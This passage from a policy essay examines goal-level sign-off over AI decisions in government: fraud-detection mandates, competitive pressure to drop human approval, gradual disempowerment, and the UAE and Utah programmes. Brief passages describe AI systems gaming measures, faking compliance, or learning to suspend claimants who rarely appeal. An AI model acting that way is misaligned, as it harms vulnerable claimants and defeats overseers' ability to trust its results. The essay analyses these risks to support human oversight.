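| Referral to a person | Pass the claim to an official if suspending it would leave a household with no income, or if the rules have two reasonable readings |
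| Reporting | Publish suspensions and confirmed mistakes every month, by region and type of claimant |
| Expiry | Lapse after six months unless the minister renews it |

The weight given to each kind of error largely determines the result. If a missed fraud counts as one penalty point and a wrongful suspension as two, the strict setting totals 35,000 points (5,000 plus twice 15,000) and the lenient one 14,000. Suspending nobody would total 20,000. By the minister's own values, the strict setting is therefore worse than having no system, although it catches three-quarters of the fraud.

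The minister also needs to know that the system understood the mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lists the step where an agent turns a mandate into its own intentions and policy among the first places delegation can fail. An agency could run the system on several thousand past claims with known answers and show the minister the results next to the mandate's wording. The minister would then be signing off on how the system applies the mandate as well as on the mandate itself.

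Caputo's proposals would keep that description up to date. A "Model and System Dossier" would document each important system's role, data, tests, monitoring and changes, and name the officials responsible for it. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper audit. An audit can show that the fraud system gave wrongful suspensions the weight the minister chose, but not that the minister chose well.

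Caputo also suggests that AI systems could follow an agency's goals more closely than human staff do. Employees have careers, convictions and habits that pull them away from those goals, while training can shape an AI system's objectives more directly. Caputo acknowledges that the training methods are still unreliable. A system may exploit flaws in how its trainers measure success, learn a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, or fake compliance.

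When ministers set a foolish target, experienced caseworkers often soften its effects by quietly using their common sense. An AI system that followed its mandate exactly would remove that protection, so the mandate's wording would matter more than the wording of instructions to civil servants does now.

### Goals that conflict in a single case

A woman does not report that her brother has moved in for six weeks to care for her after an operation. Under the rules, another adult in the home reduces her benefit. Suspending her claim would serve the aim of cutting fraud but conflict with the aim of supporting people who are ill. The mandate specifies how much weight to give a wrongful suspension, but not whether this one would be wrongful.

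Green argues that public policies are full of ambiguous and conflicting goals, and that officials need discretion to reconcile them in each case. Green says algorithms cannot do this because they follow rules fixed in advance. That fairly described most government software in 2022, but an AI system can now read the woman's letter, ask about the operation and take her answer into account.

But the system then settles whatever the minister left vague. A caseworker who takes a harsh view of visiting brothers harms a few dozen people, and a colleague down the corridor may be kinder. If the AI system applies the harsh reading, it becomes the rule for the whole country without anyone having signed it. The mandate should therefore require the system to refer a claim when the rules have two reasonable readings. The minister could settle the point once, publish the answer, and have the system apply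 it to every similar claim. Over time, these answers would give the mandate something like case law.

A related difficulty is that people often discover what they value by deciding cases. Christiano gives the example of sexual harassment, an idea that took decades to develop. For a long time, even people committed to equality could fail to see that free-wheeling talk about sex in the office might intimidate and silence women. A minister who signed off on the goal of treating staff equally before that idea developed would have left the harm out without meaning to permit it.

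Ministers can get some of this experience before they sign. The agency could give the minister 50 real claims from near the threshold and ask for a decision on each without showing the system's answer. Some of the claims would come from the honest people whom only the strict setting would suspend. If the minister keeps refusing to suspend people whom the proposed weights would suspend, the weights are probably wrong. Fifty cases will not include every kind of hardship, but a minister would find them much harder to ignore than a ratio. A few new cases every month would show whether the minister's view had changed.

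The minister can act on what they learn only if the mandate can change. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. A minister who had to go through that process to correct a weight would leave the weight alone. But if the minister could change it with a click, public approval of the original would mean little. One compromise would let the minister immediately make changes that protect more honest claimants, but require the legislature to approve any change that would lead the system to suspend more of them.

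### Measures that miss the point

Any mandate needs measures, and a system can satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose. The minister might sign a rule that no more than 5% of suspensions may be overturned on appeal. At the strict setting, the system suspends 30,000 people, 15,000 of them honest. If only one in ten of the honest people appeals, and all who do win, 1,500 suspensions are overturned, which is exactly 5%. The monthly report would show that the system had met its target even though half of its suspensions were wrong.

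The problem gets worse if the developers train the system to keep the number of successful appeals low. It could learn to suspend the claims of people who rarely appeal, such as those who are very ill or struggle to read the language, even if nobody wanted that. Caseworkers under pressure to meet a target can do the same, but a capable AI may find subtler patterns and apply them to a million claims.

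A separate team that decided 400 randomly chosen suspensions afresh would find about 200 mistakes, whatever the appeal figures were. The developers should not train the system on the team's results. This kind of check makes gaming much harder for any outcome the team can recognise. It helps less with an aim such as "strengthen family life", where the team members may disagree about what counts as success.

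### When the AI system drafts its own mandate

A minister with little time may ask an AI system to propose the weights. If it returns a 60-page mandate with 200 parameters and the minister signs without changing any, goal-level sign-off has the same defect as signing a decision unread. The consequences could be more serious, because one unread mandate governs every claim.

Still, a minister can grasp the consequences of a goal more easily than the reasoning behind most complex decisions. A minister can read "This setting suspends 2.6 more honest people for each extra fraud it catches" in a few seconds. Caputo thinks that when a choice depends on values, AI systems should lay out trade-offs like this one, show who would win and lose, and leave the choice to democratic institutions.

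The way a system presents a choice can still determine what the minister decides. A draft might give the share of honest claimants left alone as 98.5% under the strict setting and 99.8% under the lenient one. Both figures are correct and the difference looks trivial, but the strict setting affects 13,000 more honest claimants. Caputo recognises that such framing could manipulate people, and suggests a legal requirement for agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for each. A minister could also ask a claimants' organisation to write a rival draft with its own AI system. The minister can then compare the two drafts, and the choices that matter will usually be among the differences.

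### Many small delegations

Mandates that are each reasonable may together move more power than anyone intended. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that agentic systems act over long periods, so responsibility shifts from distinct decisions to continuing processes, and outcomes become harder to trace to a person. Without safeguards, officials may gradually lose discretion.

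Software updates can cause this drift even if the mandate's wording never changes. Caputo would require an agency to give notice and explain itself when an update materially changes a system's results, for example by moving an outcome past a threshold set in advance. Suppose the threshold is a 15% increase and each update raises the number of wrongful suspensions by 10%. No single update triggers a notice, but after ten of them the lenient setting's 2,000 wrongful suspensions have become nearly 5,200. The agency should therefore compare each version with the one the minister signed, as well as with the previous one. It would then have to give notice at the second update, when the total increase reaches 21%.

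Drift in scope is harder to measure. A fraud system might start estimating overpayments, then choose the order in which the agency collects them, and later decide which debts to write off. Each step is a sensible extension of the last. A department could keep a public register of everything its AI systems may decide and have the minister sign the whole list once a year, so that at least one approval covers their combined scope.

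### Keeping some decisions for people

An agency can use goal-level sign-off for only some decisions. Under a tiered scheme, it leaves routine decisions to the AI system, while officials personally approve any decision that is irreversible or affects someone's rights.

Proposals differ on which decisions most need people. Green would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and to people alone if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In cases between these, people would decide unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped. Caputo divides government work into high-volume decisions under fairly clear rules, technical rule-making, and choices between contested values, and would concentrate human attention on the last.

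The fraud system does not fit neatly into Caputo's categories. Deciding whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit is high-volume work under fairly clear rules, but choosing the threshold is a contested value judgement. The agency therefore has to categorise a system's settings as well as its decisions.

Tiers can also give the minister better options. The choice between the two settings assumed that the system would suspend claims by itself. If an official has to approve each suspension, and payments continue in the meantime, the agency could use the strict setting and have officials spend two hours on each of the 30,000 claims it flags. That would take about 38 officials and cost £1.9 million a year at £50,000 each. If they clear four in five honest claimants and mistakenly clear one in ten fraudulent ones, the agency catches 13,500 frauds and suspends 3,000 honest people. That is 3,500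 more frauds caught and 1,000 more wrongful suspensions than under the lenient setting. The officials might do worse, especially if they trust the flags too readily, but a minister who saw only the two original settings would not have considered this option.

Deciding which tier a case falls in can matter more than the approval itself. If the AI system does the sorting, it controls who gets a human decision, and a system that has misunderstood a case may well misjudge how serious it is. If 10,000 of the million claims belonged in the top tier and the system missed 5% of those, 500 people could lose their income without anyone having approved it.

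It is safer to use simple tests of observable facts that a basic program can check, such as whether a decision would stop someone's main source of income or whether the agency could reverse it within a week. These tests will miss some cases, like a short suspension that leaves a diabetic man unable to buy food. Claimants, caseworkers and the AI system should therefore be able to move a case up a tier, but only a named official should be able to move one down.

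Managers may want to shrink the top tier to save those 38 posts. The mandate should therefore define the tiers, so that moving a category of cases needs the same approval as changing the goal. The agency should also publish how many cases fall in each tier. If the number officials decide personally drops from 30,000 to 3,000 in a year while total claims stay the same, MPs will know to ask who moved the other 27,000.

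## Competitive pressure to remove human sign-off

Saving 38 salaries is one reason to let an AI system decide more cases by itself. Another is that a rival may already be doing so. A country that waits two days for an official to sign a factory permit may lose the factory to a neighbour that issues permits in a minute. Its ministers may then drop a safeguard they would prefer to keep.

### How sign-off can disappear one step at a time

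Suppose a licensing agency's AI system decides each business's application in a minute. An official then reads the file and signs it, which adds two days on average. When a neighbouring country stops requiring a signature, some firms that could set up in either country choose the faster one, and the minister asks the agency why its licences take so long.

The agency finds that last year its officials signed 20,000 licences for cafés and shops and overruled the system on 12. A later check found that the system had been right in six of those cases. On this evidence, dropping sign-off for cafés is sensible. A year later someone proposes dropping it for food factories, and then for chemical stores, citing the system's excellent record each time.

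That record is weaker evidence when the stakes are higher, because dangerous businesses are rarer than cafés. If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*. A system that has licensed 500 chemical stores without a mistake could still be wrong 0.6% of the time. If each wrong licence led to a £50 million fire, errors at that rate would cost an average of £300,000 per licence, far more than the cost of an official's time.

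The agency also starts to lose the people who could check the AI's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take over the work. An agency that plans to automate inspections by 2030 may stop hiring trainee inspectors in 2027. By 2030 it has fewer inspectors, who are overworked and miss more problems, and this strengthens the case for replacing them.

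Restoring human sign-off costs more than keeping it would have. Suppose an agency's 40 reviewers cost £2 million a year and prevent £2.5 million of harm a year, a net gain of £500,000. If the agency dismisses them, it may later have to spend £6 million recruiting and training replacements. Recovering that money would take 12 years at the same net gain, so the agency could be right not to hire replacements even though it was wrong to dismiss the original reviewers.

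### A payoff table for two states

Let *v* be what sign-off is worth to a state after subtracting the cost of review. It includes the errors that officials catch and the public's confidence that somebody answers for decisions. Let *g* be the business that a faster state takes from a slower one. If both states are equally fast, neither gains any. With *v* = 4 and *g* = 5, the payoffs are:

| | State B keeps sign-off | State B drops it |
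|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps sign-off** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **State A drops it** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

State A does better by dropping sign-off whatever State B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B keeps sign-off, and 0 instead of −1 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop sign-off and get 0, although each would get 4 if both kept it.

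A state gains by dropping sign-off whenever *g* is greater than *v*, so reversing that inequality solves the problem. If companies cared less about speed and *g* fell to 3, both states would keep sign-off. A screening program that sent officials only the doubtful files might have the same effect by making review less work and raising *v* to 6. If courts or a treaty imposed a penalty of more than 1 point for dropping sign-off, A would no longer gain by it.

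Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose B will respond to A dropping sign-off by dropping its own for good. A then gets 5 points once and nothing afterwards, instead of 4 points every year. On these figures, A should keep sign-off as long as it values each year's points at least a fifth as much as the previous year's.

Treaties and threats work only if each state can see what the other is doing, which is difficult when sign-off can be a formality. State B could keep the signature, tell its officials to approve everything within a minute, and draw factories away from A without formally breaking its promise. A useful treaty would have to cover something outsiders can measure, such as how many planted errors the officials catch.

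The table also assumes that *v* is positive. If the AI system rarely makes mistakes, *v* may well be negative for parking permits. Both states would then be better off without sign-off, and competition would only make them drop it sooner.

A treasury may also misjudge *v*, because its budget includes the reviewers' salaries but little of the harm to a family wrongly refused a benefit. If it thinks *v* is −1 when it is 4, it will drop sign-off even without competitive pressure.

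### Do civil administrations compete?

An army that waits for approval can lose a battle, and a slow firm can go bankrupt. A benefits agency has no such rival, since a woman in Leeds cannot claim disability benefit from Denmark instead, even if Denmark processes claims faster. For pensions, prisons and school places, *g* is close to zero.

Competition is stronger where people or companies can choose between governments, as they can for company registration, drug trials and investor visas. Governments also compete when voters compare them with their neighbours. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case found in 1995 that American voters judged a governor's tax rises partly by what neighbouring states had done. Voters might likewise judge a six-week wait for a passport more harshly if people across the border wait six days. They can compare waiting times much more easily than wrongful refusals,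 so this competition probably rewards speed more than accuracy.

Civil agencies are most like armies when they defend their computers, because they have to respond as fast as the attacker moves. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The need to respond quickly is a reason to let a program block intruders without human sign-off, but not to let it refuse someone a pension that way.

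Most of the pressure on civil administrations therefore seems to come from inside the government, through budgets, targets and ministers' careers. That makes it easier to resist than military competition, since a government can change its own targets without negotiating with anyone, although pressure from a finance ministry can be as strong as pressure from a foreign rival.

### States that no longer need their officials

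Kulveit and colleagues consider more broadly what happens when states stop needing people. They think economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote, buy things and go on strike. The less obvious reason is that these systems cannot work without human labour and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers and police to protect it, and officials to carry out its orders, so it cannot neglect or antagonise too many of them.

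AI could reduce a government's dependence on its citizens. If companies' AI systems produced most of the tax revenue, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can become less responsive to their people.

Governments may have three motives for replacing officials with AI. They fear falling behind other states, and they expect AI administration to be cheaper and faster. Rulers may also want more control, since a human official may refuse an order or build an independent power base, while an AI system that the rulers successfully control will do neither.

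A government could keep human sign-off and still lose many of the people who might have refused to carry out an order. Suppose a minister signs an unlawful order to deport 5,000 people. With human staff, someone has to find the files, draft the letters, book the flights and guard the passengers, and any of these people can object or tell a journalist. The Dutch legal adviser who wrote that the tax authority had wronged parents was this kind of check, even though her superiors did nothing. If AI systems do the work, signing the order may be the only step a human takes.

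Kulveit and colleagues also describe an outcome in which democratic procedures continue but matter less. Politicians formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Human sign-off would then be largely ceremonial across the whole state. In their worst case, humanity permanently loses its influence and perhaps dies out. They propose tentative remedies and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

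Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account is too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down, so people in their account slide towards disaster without organising, fighting back or changing their minds. Jedlička also borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventing a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

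British students gave a small example of the missing feedback in August 2020, when the government abandoned an algorithm's exam results four days after publishing them. The algorithm had lowered many of the grades their teachers had predicted. But each student could see the grade, and hundreds of thousands received theirs on the same day. It may be much harder to organise against an agency that has cut its reviewers from 40 to 35.

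Kulveit and colleagues do anticipate resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might restrain them. Jedlička says only that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, not that resistance would succeed. One mechanism Jedlička lists, lock-in, would make a lost safeguard harder to restore. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that people would end up in control.

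The premise about dependence is also questionable. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections also depend on people, since somebody has to count the votes and soldiers have to accept the result. The disagreement is partly about whether voting would still protect anyone if machines did those jobs.

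### The United Arab Emirates' programme

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan in April 2026 and described its purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said AI could now run a series of actions "without human intervention" and would become the government's "executive partner".

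He also said the government would assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopted the new standards. A minister who insists that officials read every decision may therefore get a poor assessment, even if no other country is competing with the UAE. The government has chosen to create a large *g* in the payoff table.

In May the Cabinet told each ministry and federal body to form a team, headed by its minister or chief, to carry out the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The Cabinet also chose the first services to convert and approved training for 80,000 employees. The first four AI agents work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day "sprints" to build their own agents, Middle East AI News reported.

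The programme then moved closer to the Cabinet. In September ministers approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor", made up of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the effects of proposals and make recommendations. They also approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", intended to keep work going and speed up decisions (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). That month Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy prime minister who oversees the programme, said that agentic AI should help to "shape policies and decisions" (Aletihad, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026).

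On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run AI agents. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the targets. Besides converting half of its operations, services and procedures, the government wants to halve the time operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%, and run at least 90% of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. An AI assistant called Mira is due to give the public access to services from March 2027.

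Two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners for FedAI (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). It also chose nine technology companies to help train staff to use AI agents in their daily work (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). The training could make staff better overseers, but an official who is very good at using an agent may still be unable to assess a tax case without it.

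UAE officials have said little about human approval. The news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 of them discussed ways to classify tasks under the principle "human leads, AI enables" at a workshop in August. Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that in October the AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, described an "agents control tower" for tracking AI systems' decisions. The name suggests monitoring, and perhaps a power to intervene, but officials could monitor decisions without approving any of them.

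The government's public accounts of the Cabinet meetings in April, May, September and November do not identify any decision that a person must approve before it takes effect. The work on classifying tasks may still identify some. The November target was for models "supported by" agentic AI, which sounds less autonomous than what the government announced in April. A system that drafts decisions for officials to make and one that refuses licences by itself might count equally towards the 50% target.

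Some people in the region want clearer limits. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, argues that institutions must maintain human judgement and accountability to preserve trust. Experts interviewed for Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) warned that policy documents must become working controls. The pressure to do this may be weaker in the UAE than in a democracy, since voters cannot remove the government and the half-elected federal assembly is mainly advisory.

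### Doctors in Utah and rule-writers in Washington

Utah is openly phasing out human approval in one small area of medicine. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI system has made it, and after that reviews only a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October.

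The pilot thus starts with affirmative approval and ends with sampling. People still control the limits throughout, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The state regulates the prescriptions and does not write them, but it faces the same question as a benefits agency about when a professional's signature no longer justifies the delay.

A clean record for 100 patients would show only that the rate of bad prescriptions was probably below about 3%, and a clean record for 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. This is reasonable evidence for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a patient can stop using the cream, but poor evidence for a drug that kills one patient in 1,000. A state that used the same thresholds for stronger medicines would repeat the mistake of the agency that licensed chemical stores because of its record with cafés.

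The US Department of Transportation has used AI earlier in the decision process, to draft regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica's *Government by AI?* reported that the department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect.

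Officials still have to approve these rules. American agencies must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments before a named official issues the final version. But faster drafting can weaken the approval without anyone changing the procedure. Suppose the department's lawyers have 2,000 hours a year to review drafts. They can spend 40 hours on each draft if there are 50, but only four hours if there are 500. If another agency issues rules at the faster rate, the lawyers' managers may well ask why their department can't.

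### What holds sign-off in place

Courts can discourage governments from making decisions without human reasons. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against the same transportation department because its safety agency had not properly explained why it was scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. A rule that nobody in the department can justify would be vulnerable to a similar challenge. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not protect privacy well enough.

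Unions have a direct interest in keeping officials employed, and New York's legislature has passed protections against state employees losing their jobs or hours to AI. Such protections help preserve the staff that meaningful sign-off requires, but they don't ensure that reviewers have more than ten seconds for each file.

Voters can punish a government when its mistakes are visible, as the students' protests showed, and courts can make it pay compensation. The UAE's Cabinet has approved drafting a law on AI in health care that will include rules on legal liability. Liability could also encourage ceremonial sign-off, if a hospital or software supplier wants a human name on each decision mainly to shift the blame to that person.

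Most of these forces do more to keep humans signing off on decisions than to ensure that they exercise judgement. They can also weaken, as when the European Union postponed its oversight requirements for high-risk AI.

Institutions may nevertheless change more slowly than the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers people can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

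If they are right, sign-off will disappear unevenly. Agencies might drop it first for licences and tax calculations, where officials can measure the system's accuracy, and much later for budgets and hospital closures. Governments would then have time to learn from the early cases. The UAE's two-year deadline tests this view, because a government can order its institutions to move faster than they would on their own. A department can also start using AI informally long before it changes its rules, for example when an official pastes a case file into a chatbot and signs the answer.

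Slow institutions are only a temporary safeguard unless someone uses the delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want reform of institutions, not a defence of the way they work now. A department that keeps sign-off because its old software requires it will probably lose sign-off when it replaces the software.

### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2026 several leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

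Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

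Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Much of government administration falls between the two. Refusing one housing benefit claim is a task, but deciding every claim in the country, including how to read the rules when they are unclear, comes much closer to governing. An agency could hand the whole job to AI while describing each part as a task.

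On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for the agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

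None of these statements commits a government or a company to human sign-off on any particular decision. Wang and Altman expressed a general principle, and Amodei's democratic processes could consist of a parliament passing a law that lets AI decide benefit claims. Burnham's first guardrail calls for monitoring and a power to intervene, so Britain could satisfy it with a system that decides every claim by itself, as long as officials monitored the results and could stop it. To guarantee human sign-off, Parliament would have to name the decisions that need a person's approval, as it did when it required a Secretary of State to decide personally whether to issue interception warrants.
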